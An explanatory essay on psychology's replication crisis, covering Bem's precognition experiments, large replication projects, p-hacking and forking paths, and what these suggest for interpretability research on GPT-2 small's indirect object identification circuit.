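# Psychology's replication crisis and its lessons for interpretability research

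## What was the replication crisis, and why compare interpretability research with it?

The replication crisis was a period, mostly in the 2010s, when psychologists repeated published studies and failed to reproduce many of the results. They traced much of the problem to ordinary research habits and changed how they plan, report and check their work. Interpretability researchers study what neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots and image recognisers, compute internally and how that computation produces their outputs. Several researchers suspect that this younger field is vulnerable to some of the errors psychologists made.

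### Bem's experiments on precognition

A paper about seeing the future helped set off the crisis. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal, reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 Cornell students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer picked the position only after each guess, so a student who beat chance would have responded to something that had not yet happened. Students found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, where blind guessing gives 50%, and other pictures 49.8% of the time. Most of the other experiments reversed the order of events in familiar psychological effects. In one, participants remembered words better if they practised them after the memory test. Eight of the nine experiments passed the field's usual statistical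 test.

Few psychologists believed Bem's conclusion, but methodologists were worried by how normal his methods looked. LeBel and Peters (2011), in *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, judged that his rigour and reporting generally exceeded the field's standards. They argued that psychologists should therefore revise their beliefs about accepted research practice rather than their beliefs about time and causality. Engber (2017), in *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real*, described the paper as "both methodologically sound and logically insane", but *Daryl Bem and Arthur Conan Doyle* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objected that the study had been bad work all along, no better than other notorious papers of the time. On either view, a top journal's normal checks let through a result that almost nobody accepted.

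Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, called the field's methods "too weak, too malleable". They pointed out that the curtain experiment had also used neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, but participants beat chance only with the erotic ones. If participants had beaten chance with the positive pictures instead, Bem could have offered a different explanation to fit that result. In an earlier guide to writing articles, Bem had advised psychologists to "go on a fishing expedition" in their data. Wagenmakers and colleagues accepted this kind of exploration, but they objected to researchers using the same data to find a hypothesis and then test it without telling the reader.

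They also calculated that a casino gambler who could foresee red or black 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke. Casinos still make profits, which suggests that gamblers don't have this ability.

Later evidence went against Bem. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat the work, of which seven failed and one gave mixed results. Bem and colleagues defended the effect by pooling many experiments. Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptic's review, objected that most of the pooled studies predated the 2011 paper and that proponents of extrasensory perception (ESP) had run almost all of the earlier ones. According to an update to *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a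 critical blog post, Bem and other believers later worked with sceptics on a study that found no evidence of an effect.

### The statistical terms

We can define the vocabulary with a small invented experiment. A psychologist gives 25 people coffee and 25 people a decaffeinated drink, then asks everyone to memorise a list of words. The coffee group recalls 11.8 words on average and the other group 10.0. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score is from the group's average, is 3 words in each group.

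The **effect size** describes how big the difference is. A common measure, Cohen's d, divides the gap between the averages by the standard deviation: (11.8 − 10.0) / 3 = 0.6. Bem's nine experiments averaged d = 0.22, which is small.

The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if coffee makes no difference. With n people in each group, the test statistic is t = d × √(n/2), here 0.6 × √12.5, or about 2.12. That corresponds to a p-value of about .04. If the drinks were equivalent and the psychologist repeated the experiment many times, about 4% of the runs would show a gap at least this wide just because of who was assigned to each group.

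Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05, the **significance threshold**. A **false positive** is a significant result when there is no real effect. If coffee does nothing, a psychologist who runs one test, chosen in advance, will still get a false positive 5% of the time.

**Statistical power** is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If coffee really adds 1.5 words (d = 0.5), the psychologist would get a significant result only about 41% of the time with 25 people per group, and would need 64 per group to reach 80%. Bem set a minimum of 100 participants because that gave 80% power to detect an effect of 0.25, counting only results in the predicted direction.

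People often misread the p-value as the probability that the effect is absent, and the two can differ enormously. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrated this with Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing data equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the data are under that hypothesis than under its rival. If a reader gives precognition a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, and a flawless experiment produces data 19 times likelier if precognition exists, the reader should raise that probability only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still practically zero.

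### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Researchers use "it replicated" loosely, which undermines the comparison between psychology and interpretability research. *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science* (Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the three checks named in its title.

*Reproduction* means running the same analysis on the same data. For example, a colleague reruns the original code on the coffee spreadsheet and checks whether the result is still p = .04. The attempt can fail because the data or code have gone missing, or because the result is different, which suggests that someone made a mistake.

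*Robustness* means that the result survives other defensible analyses of the same data. The colleague might compare medians instead of averages, or leave out two people who misunderstood the instructions. If the coffee effect then disappears, it may still be real, but the original result depended on the choice of analysis.

*Replication* means testing the same claim on newly collected data, here 50 new people. The crisis is named after this check because so many published findings failed it. No replication is exact, since the people, the room and the year all differ. Nosek and colleagues therefore treat a study as a replication when researchers believe the differences should not affect the result.

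A finding can pass all three checks and still be wrong. If the coffee drinkers always sat in a quieter room, the room could produce the effect every time, even if coffee had no effect.

### What an interpretability study does

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it scores every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The model's activations are the numbers that pass between components as it runs. Anyone can download the model and read all of them, but they are hard to interpret because they have no labels.

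In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this behaviour indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still lists the behaviour among the field's widely studied cases.

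Researchers have to choose how to measure even the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and recorded how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the average lead was 3.56 and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, but the network gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same network on the same task, so the network's measured performance depends a lot on the set-up.

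One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one left over. Interpretability researchers have several tools for finding out whether GPT-2 small does something like this, and the tools support different claims.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. A researcher could record the activations at the last word of several thousand such sentences and train a probe to pick out the repeated name. If the probe works on new sentences, the researcher can claim that the information is present in those activations, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about probes in general.

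A **sparse autoencoder** is an additional model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. A person then reads examples of text on which a feature is active and names the feature based on their interpretation of those examples. If one feature were active on the second "John", and on repeated names elsewhere, the researcher might claim that the network represents "this name has come up before" as a distinct unit.

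**Ablation** means removing an activation to see how the output changes. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero had given them noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output. The average keeps the information that a name belongs in that position but removes which name it is. If Mary's lead then collapses, the researcher can claim that the head contributes to the behaviour.

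The reverse inference is riskier. Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called Name Mover Heads, that copy the remaining name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so.

**Patching** replaces an activation with one from another input. The researcher runs the network on the Mary and John sentence but inserts one head's output from a sentence about three other people. If the lead shrinks, the original output carried information that helps decide between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues refined the method so that the substituted value reaches only chosen later components, which lets a researcher make claims about the paths between components as well as the components themselves. They found the Name Mover Heads this way. Patching two other heads made the lead grow, so those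 heads normally work against the right answer.

The most ambitious of the five claims is that a **circuit**, a subset of the network's components and connections, carries out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. In outline, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, others use that signal to steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name.

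To test it, they ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit. The lead stayed within 0.46 of its original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full network's performance. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full network and checked whether the two still behaved alike. For most sets of heads they did, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as much as the original lead. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer, came about as close to the full network on the first test as the larger circuit did. Wang and colleagues reported all these results themselves and said that their explanation had gaps.

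### The comparison

Psychologists and interpretability researchers both infer hidden processes from measurements, and both make many choices between the measurement and the conclusion, such as which pictures or sentences to use, what to score, what to leave out, and what to compare against. The fields differ considerably in other ways. Bem had to recruit students, offer them $5 or course credit, and keep each session short, while Wang and colleagues could generate 100,000 sentences from templates. Interpretability researchers can also record every activation, delete a component, put it back, and run the same sentence again, whereas Bem saw only his participants' responses. Bem based his case on p-values, while Wang and colleagues argued mainly from the size of the changes they caused and from how closely the circuit matched the network.

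Researchers have published versions of this comparison for some years, at first about machine learning as a whole. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) proposed that machine learning researchers adopt several of psychology's reforms, but noted that the analogy is limited because machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline. *The worst of both worlds* (2022) compared errors in learning from data in psychology and machine learning. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies one reform, recording hypotheses and analysis plans before the results are known, to experiments on AI agents.

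*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites psychology's crisis as a precedent, although it takes its title and main parallel from a brain-scanning study of a dead fish. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is probably the most direct application so far. It takes methods that psychologists developed for studying analysts' choices and uses them on circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small.

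## How often do psychology findings replicate?

Bem's paper was a single case. Three large projects have since tried to measure how many ordinary psychology findings fail when repeated. In each one, roughly half of the findings or fewer passed the usual test, and the typical effect was about half its published size or smaller. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results, partly because they don't agree on what counts as a successful replication.

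### The three large projects

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the 270 authors in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. To limit cherry-picking, the coordinators had teams choose from small batches of articles, released in order of publication. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in an article. It picked one key result before collecting data, asked the original authors for materials and comments on its plan, and posted the plan publicly.

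Of the 97 original studies that reported a positive result, only 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when replicated. The average replication had 92% power to detect the original effect, so about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect was real and accurately measured. The average effect also fell from r = 0.40 to r = 0.20. The correlation coefficient r, another measure of effect size, runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.20 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

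Findings in cognitive psychology, which covers subjects such as memory and learning, replicated more often (21 of 42) than findings in social psychology (14 of 55). The Open Science Collaboration attributed part of this gap to weaker original effects in social psychology. Cognitive psychologists are also more likely to test the same people repeatedly, which increases statistical power.

The Open Science Collaboration repeated almost every study only once, so it learned little about any particular finding. *Many Labs 2* (2018) retested only 28 findings, but it tested each one in about half of its 125 samples, which together included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen findings (54%) replicated, and 14 still did at a significance threshold of .0001 instead of .05, so almost all of the successes were clear-cut. The median effect size was d = 0.60 in the original studies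 and d = 0.15 in the replications. The 28 classic and contemporary findings were not chosen at random, so 54% is not an estimate of the replication rate for psychology as a whole.

The largest measurement comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. The team began with a random sample of papers, but cost and the availability of suitable researchers determined which studies it could repeat.

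Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated a rate that gives each paper equal weight. If three of a paper's four claims replicated, it counted as 0.75 of a success. By this measure, 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. Another 9.7% produced a significant result in the opposite direction. In psychology, 28.4 of 58 papers (49.0%) replicated, close to the overall rate.

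Across claims, the median effect fell from r = 0.24 in the original studies to 0.13 in the replications. Across papers, it fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and in psychology papers from 0.29 to 0.11. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results, and a result is more likely to be positive when chance has exaggerated the effect.

The difference between 36% in 2015 and 49% in 2026 does not show progress, because the two projects sampled different journals and used different methods. Tyner and colleagues also found no significant trend by year of publication. Neither project covers research published after 2018, when many of psychology's reforms were still new.

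### Checks on the original data

SCORE researchers also ran the two checks that need no new participants. For reproduction, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that data had been shared for only 144 (24%). For 38 others, the researchers were able to rebuild the dataset from its underlying sources. They then checked 143 papers and got exactly the published numbers for 53.6% and at least roughly the same numbers for 73.5%.

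Miske and colleagues exactly reproduced results from 75% of papers when they had both the data and the original code, but only 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset. These figures come from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested robustness by taking one claim from each of 100 studies and having at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data for each. Of these reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Some published findings are therefore doubtful even before they are tested on new data. Effect sizes matched less often, with only 34% of reanalyses coming within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d.

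### What counts as success

So far, "replicated" has meant that the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. Researchers also use other criteria, and the same study can meet one but fail another.

The table shows three invented replications of the earlier coffee experiment, which had 25 people per group, d = 0.6 and p = .04. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the new data do not rule out at the .05 level. The pooled estimate combines the original and the replication, giving more weight to the more precise result.

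| People per group | New effect (d) | Significant, same direction? | Original d of 0.6 inside the new 95% interval? | Pooled estimate significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | Yes (p = .035) | No (0.02 to 0.58) | Yes |
| 100 | 0.25 | No (p = .08) | No (−0.03 to 0.53) | Yes |
| 25 | 0.10 | No (p = .73) | Yes (−0.45 to 0.65) | No |

Each criterion has a weakness. The significance test treats d = 0.30 as a success and d = 0.25 as a failure, although they are nearly the same. The interval test passes the small study that found almost nothing, because that study's interval is so wide, but fails the large study that found a real but smaller effect. Pooling makes a successful replication more likely because it counts the original result again, and that result was in the sample only because it was positive.

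The choice of criterion matters just as much with real data. The Open Science Collaboration found a success rate of 36% by significance, 47% by the interval test and 68% by pooling. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% with the interval test to 74.8% with pooling.

The interval test was therefore more lenient than the significance test in 2015 and much stricter in 2026. Sample size probably explains much of the difference. The median replication had roughly 70 participants in the earlier project and 545 in the later one. Larger samples give narrower intervals, which exclude the original effect more easily. In the blog post *The statistical conclusions in Gilbert*, Lakens (2016) called the 2015 interval figure "basically impossible to interpret".

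*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, September 2026) tested SCORE's 13 criteria on sample sizes like those in the project. None could reliably show whether a finding had replicated, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. López-Nicolás then used meta-analysis, which combines results from several studies, to estimate the effect behind each pair. The estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, the analysis rejected the hypothesis of no effect for 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs.

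This range is compatible with the lower success rates above, because an effect can be a third of its published size and still be distinguishable from zero. Whether that is good news depends on the original claim. *Replicability* (2025) argues that claiming an effect is merely non-zero has no scientific value, and that researchers should instead decide how large an effect must be to matter and test whether it exceeds that size.

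### The dispute over fidelity and power

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) published the best-known criticism of the 2015 project, *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*. They said that the Open Science Collaboration had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with high reproducibility.

One of their arguments was about fidelity, meaning how closely a replication follows the original. Replications succeeded more often when the original authors had endorsed the plan for repeating their study, and Gilbert and colleagues concluded that departures from the original methods had "biased the replication studies toward failure". The blogger deevybee (2018) pointed out that the unendorsed group included authors who had never responded. Authors could also have withheld their endorsement for reasons unrelated to the method, such as private doubts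 about their own finding. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that departures from the original methods caused the failures.

Gilbert and colleagues also argued that the project had too little power, so a single replication could easily miss a real effect. This objection has some merit, because the project's 92% power assumed that the original effect sizes were correct. To get 92% power for a coffee effect of d = 0.6, a psychologist needs 64 people per group. If the true effect is 0.3, the same study has only about 39% power. A project could therefore have a success rate close to 36% even if every effect it tested was real but half its published size.

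The p-values of the failed replications can help show whether low power explains the failures. If all the effects were real but half as large as first reported, about three-quarters of the failures would have p-values below .5. If there were no effects at all, slightly under half would. The Open Science Collaboration found that the p-values of its 64 non-significant replications were spread widely, with only a slight excess of low ones, and concluded that low power could not be the only explanation. Lakens thought that nobody could know how many replications should have failed by chance, and any estimate does depend on the true effect sizes, which are unknown.

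This objection applies much less to SCORE's replications. Those that collected new data had a median power of 94.5% to detect an effect three-quarters the size of the original, and about half of them still failed.

Brian Nosek, the 2015 project's corresponding author, and 43 colleagues answered Gilbert's group in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016). They accused the critics of statistical misconceptions and of drawing causal conclusions from selectively interpreted correlations. But they also said the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and did not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues welcomed this as an admission that there were no grounds for pessimism, leaving out the statement that optimism was not yet justified either.

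### Hidden moderators

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect, such as the participants' culture. If an effect depends on a moderator that nobody has noticed, a careful replication can fail even though the original result was correct. Tyner and colleagues give the example of repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Researchers today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's features mattered in the 2009 study, and the original researchers may not have known.

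*Many Labs 2* is the most direct test of this explanation because it used the same protocol for a given finding across dozens of samples. If unnoticed local conditions often decided whether an effect appeared, results for the same finding should have varied widely across samples. Instead, *Many Labs 2* reports that effect sizes depended more on the effect being studied than on the sample or setting.

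This evidence can't rule out a moderator that all the samples had in common. For example, if an effect appeared only among students of an earlier generation, every modern laboratory would miss it. But hidden moderators also explain poorly which findings failed to replicate in 2015. Of the original results with p below .001, 63% replicated, compared with 18% of those with p above .04. We would expect this gap if the weaker results included more flukes, but there is no obvious reason for hidden moderators to be more common among them.

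### Is "replicable" a stable verdict?

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, object to counting successes and failures at all, because no replication is exact and each one therefore has its own probability of success.

Suppose 100 laboratories each try to replicate a finding once and 50 succeed. Every laboratory might have had a 50% chance of success, or the effect might always appear under the conditions in half of the laboratories and never in the others. The count is the same in both cases, but the implications for the finding are very different.

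Buzbas and Devezer also consider a series of replications that all make the same choices about matters the theory leaves open, such as materials and procedure. Let μ be the average success rate across all the choices the theory allows, and let ρ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the rate varies between them. The variance of the estimated success rate then cannot fall below μ(1 − μ)ρ, however many replications the series includes. With μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is at least about 16 percentage points. Buzbas and Devezer argue that under realistic conditions researchers cannot reliably distinguish a finding that replicates 80% of the time from one that replicates 20% of the time, and that success rates therefore cannot establish that psychology has a crisis.

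The limit on precision is less damaging in practice. Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge that replication projects do not fit the assumption behind it, because each laboratory makes its own choices. When they model this, the estimate of the average keeps improving as replications accumulate, but the counts still contain no information about how much findings vary around it. Effect sizes are more informative than a yes-or-no result, and they shrank in all three projects.

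The objection is more persuasive against treating 49% as a fixed property of psychology, or against sorting individual findings into "replicable" and "not replicable". Tyner and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say that whether any single study replicates matters little in the long run, because researchers establish replicability through evidence that builds up over time.

### What one failed replication shows

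The Open Science Collaboration wrote that its 100 replications had not established whether any of the effects were true or false. A replication can fail because the original was a false positive, because the new sample was unlucky, because the method or participants differed in a way nobody noticed, or because the replicators made a mistake. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, since it can repeat a flaw in the original, such as the quieter room in the coffee experiment.

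A failed replication should still lower a reader's confidence in the finding, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that coffee has an effect of d = 0.6 and that it has no effect. A psychologist competently repeats the experiment with 64 people per group and doesn't find a significant effect in the original direction. That would happen 8% of the time if the effect were 0.6, and 97.5% of the time if there were no effect. The reader should therefore lower the probability that the effect is real from 50% to about 8%.

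The same failure would be much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.3. The replication would miss an effect of that size 61% of the time, so a reader weighing it against no effect should lower its probability only from 50% to about 38%. One competent failed replication can therefore be strong evidence against an effect as large as the published one and still leave a smaller effect quite plausible.

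## How can honest analysis produce false findings?

A replication may fail because the original result was a false positive. The 5% false-positive rate holds only if researchers choose the test before seeing the data, and they usually make some of their choices afterward.

Psychologists decide when to stop collecting data, which participants to leave out, which groups to compare and which measures to combine, often without a single right answer. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They checked how about 30 articles in the journal *Psychological Science* handled unusually fast or slow responses. Some researchers threw out responses faster than 100 milliseconds, and others threw out those faster than 300. Cut-offs for slow responses ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these might be reasonable,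 so a researcher who hopes for a significant result can easily come to believe that the cut-off that produces one is correct. Interpretability researchers have similar latitude when they search for a circuit.

### Why more tests mean more false positives

If there is no effect, a single test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a researcher runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

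1 − 0.95^k

Suppose a psychologist tests whether coffee affects five unrelated things, and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Even if coffee affects none of them, there is a 23% chance that at least one test will show an "effect". With 14 tests, the chance is 51%.

Most measures in a real study are related, so the false-positive rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. If the psychologist tested both the number and the percentage of words each person recalled, the two tests would always agree, so the second would add no risk. Now suppose she tests recall on the same day and again a week later. If the coffee group happened to include more people with good memories, it would probably do better both times. The second test would often repeat the first test's error instead of adding a new one, so the overall rate would be above 5% but below the formula's 9.75%.

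### The simulation

Simmons and colleagues estimated how much four common choices by researchers raise the rate of false positives. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random samples, drawing every observation from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. The basic experiment had two groups of 20. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below .05.

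In the first scenario, the researcher has two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and can test either one or their average. This raises the false-positive rate to 9.5%. The rate is below the 14.3% that three independent tests would give because the average overlaps heavily with both measures.

In the second case, the researcher tests for an effect with 20 people per group. If the result isn't significant, she adds ten more per group and tests again. This procedure has a false-positive rate of 7.7%.

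The third choice involves a covariate, an extra variable that the analysis adjusts for. Simmons and colleagues randomly labelled each simulated participant male or female. The researcher can ignore gender, adjust for it, or test whether the effect differs between men and women. With these options, the false-positive rate is 11.7%, which includes cases where only the difference in effect between men and women is significant. Choosing only whether to adjust for gender would raise the rate less.

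In the last case, the researcher runs three conditions, such as a low, medium and high dose. She can compare any two and drop the third, or test for a trend across all three. Having these options gives a false-positive rate of 12.6%.

The harm grows quickly when the researcher combines these choices, as the results from Simmons and colleagues show.

| Choices left open | False positives at p < .05 | False positives at p < .01 |
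|---|---|---|
| Two outcome measures | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding participants after a look | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Optional use of gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Optional dropping of a condition | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| First two combined | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| First three combined | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher free to make all four choices can combine three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions into up to 72 analyses. If these were independent, she would get at least one false positive 98% of the time. Because they overlap so much, the rate is 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would give.

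The 60.7% figure is the false-positive rate for a researcher who studies an effect that doesn't exist and is willing to use every option. It is not the proportion of psychology's findings that are false, which also depends on how often psychologists study real effects and how many of these options they use. The rate could be higher with common choices that Simmons and colleagues left out, such as excluding participants or picking from more than two outcomes.

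"False-Positive Psychology" looked more closely at the decision to add participants, because many psychologists thought it was harmless. A researcher who starts with ten people per group, tests again each time she adds one more to each group, and gives up at 50 per group will get a false positive 22% of the time. The p-value drifts up and down as data come in, and she stops the first time it falls below .05, though it might well have risen again if she had kept going.

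If a researcher fixes the sample size in advance and runs one test, the false-positive rate is 5% whether she recruits 20 people or 20,000. Some readers have misunderstood this. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quoted an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that cited their earlier paper to defend a small sample, on the grounds that an unnecessarily large one could have biased the results towards a false positive.

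### The song that made people younger

Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments. For one, they reported that 20 University of Pennsylvania undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track called "Kalimba", and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for father's age, they found that the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5, with a p-value of .04. A song can't change anyone's date of birth, so the result had to be a false positive.

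Everything in this account was true, but Simmons and colleagues had deliberately left out details. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a children's song, and dropped that condition. They had checked for significance after every session of about ten people, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also collected about a dozen pieces of information from each student, including their political orientation and their answer to the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap was 0.9 years and the p-value was .33.

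The first account met the reporting standards of the time. Simmons and colleagues thought the complete one would be "all but impossible to publish". Readers of the first account could not tell that the result depended on adjusting for father's age, and that adjustment seems reasonable in a study of people's ages.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one analysis may have the same problem as in the simulation. It depends on whether she would have run a different analysis if the data had come out differently.

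Suppose the coffee psychologist measures word recall and reaction time, which are unrelated. She plots the data, sees a clearer gap in reaction time, and tests only that. If coffee affects neither, her false-positive rate is still 9.75%, the same as if she had run both tests and reported the better one. This is because she used the plot to pick the measure that would give the lower p-value.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, y is the data, φ (phi) is the full set of analytic choices, and T(y; φ) is the resulting test. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ before seeing y. A researcher who goes fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken thought most psychologists instead ran one test but made choices that depended on the data, written as T(y; φ(y)).

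This is easy to do without noticing, because a scientific hypothesis is usually vaguer than a statistical one. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who thinks Democrats will do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, she can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. She also has to decide where independents belong. Each of these analyses would seem natural to someone who had seen only the data that led to it.

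Gelman and Loken's real examples include a 2013 paper in which Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. In the same journal and year, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 in a study of fertility and voting. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken believed them, but pointed out that a result for red alone, or pink alone, would have supported the same hypothesis.

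Bem made a similar defence of his precognition experiment. He said that earlier research had led him to predict success with erotic pictures, and that he had not explored the data to find this result. Gelman and Loken accepted his account of his motives but, like Wagenmakers and colleagues, thought he could have explained other results too. If students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, for example, he could have said that arousal interfered with their precognition.

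It can be fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on what they would have done in imagined repetitions of the study. The argument's weakness is that nobody can check it for a particular paper, so Gelman and Loken relied on indirect signs, such as the lack of a preregistered plan and the different definitions of fertility in similar studies.

Some choices that depend on the data are probably much less harmful. Rubin (2017), in *The garden of forking paths*, describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it makes the answers less consistent with each other in the current sample. This is a forking path, since another sample might have led her to keep the question. But if she decides without knowing how the groups differ, she has little opportunity to favour a significant result.

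Gelman and Loken had some sympathy for researchers who admit they would have reported something else if the data had been different, because a paper should report what its authors found. But they said these researchers can't also claim that a result this strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The pattern may be real, but it is exploratory and needs a new test.

### P-hacking and after-the-fact predictions

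P-hacking means changing the analysis until a result passes the significance threshold. A researcher may do this deliberately or may sincerely believe that each change is an improvement. In the "forking paths" problem, where the data influence the choice of analysis, a researcher might run only one test and never see a non-significant p-value.

In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, Gelman (2018) worried that talk of cheating might lead critics to accuse honest scientists who had made statistical mistakes. He also worried that it would lead researchers who knew they weren't cheating to assume their work was fine.

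A different practice, often called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), is to present a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had been a prediction. Suppose the coffee psychologist finds no overall effect, notices a difference among left-handed people, and writes an introduction predicting that coffee helps left-handers. Readers would not know how many other groups she could have picked.

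A researcher can falsely claim to have predicted a result without p-hacking. A psychologist might plan a single test, expecting coffee to improve recall, and find that it significantly harms recall. Her p-value would be sound, but if she then claimed to have predicted the harm, readers would think her theory had passed a test that it had failed. A p-hacker, by contrast, may have held the hypothesis she reports from the start.

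### How common were these practices?

For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities, asking whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. They received 2,155 responses (36%), although a third of the respondents did not finish the survey.

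John and colleagues told everyone that they would donate to charity for each response. For one group, they also said that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were, as judged by a scoring algorithm. The algorithm compared people's answers about themselves with their estimates of how others would answer. In this group:

- 66.5% had failed to report all of a study's outcome measures
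- 58.0% had decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance
- 50.0% had selectively reported studies that "worked"
- 43.4% had decided whether to exclude data after seeing how this changed the results
- 35.0% had reported an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it
- 27.4% had failed to report all of a study's conditions
- 1.7% had falsified data.

Among those who finished the version with the incentive, 94% admitted to at least one practice. The incentive raised admission rates most for practices that psychologists found harder to defend. Without it, only 27.0% admitted to inventing a prediction and 0.6% to falsifying data.

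People who admitted to a practice usually thought they had been justified. Their average rating was 1.7, where 1 meant "possibly" defensible and 2 meant "yes". When John and colleagues later asked a smaller group to rate the practices in general, the ratings were much lower. This fits the account in *False-Positive Psychology*, in which honest researchers persuade themselves that a convenient choice is correct.

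In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) objected that many of the questions were ambiguous. A careful psychologist might run dozens of minor checks, leave most of them out of the article for lack of space, and truthfully say that she hadn't reported every measure. Almost anyone could admit to selectively reporting studies that worked, because journals rarely have space for pilot studies that didn't.

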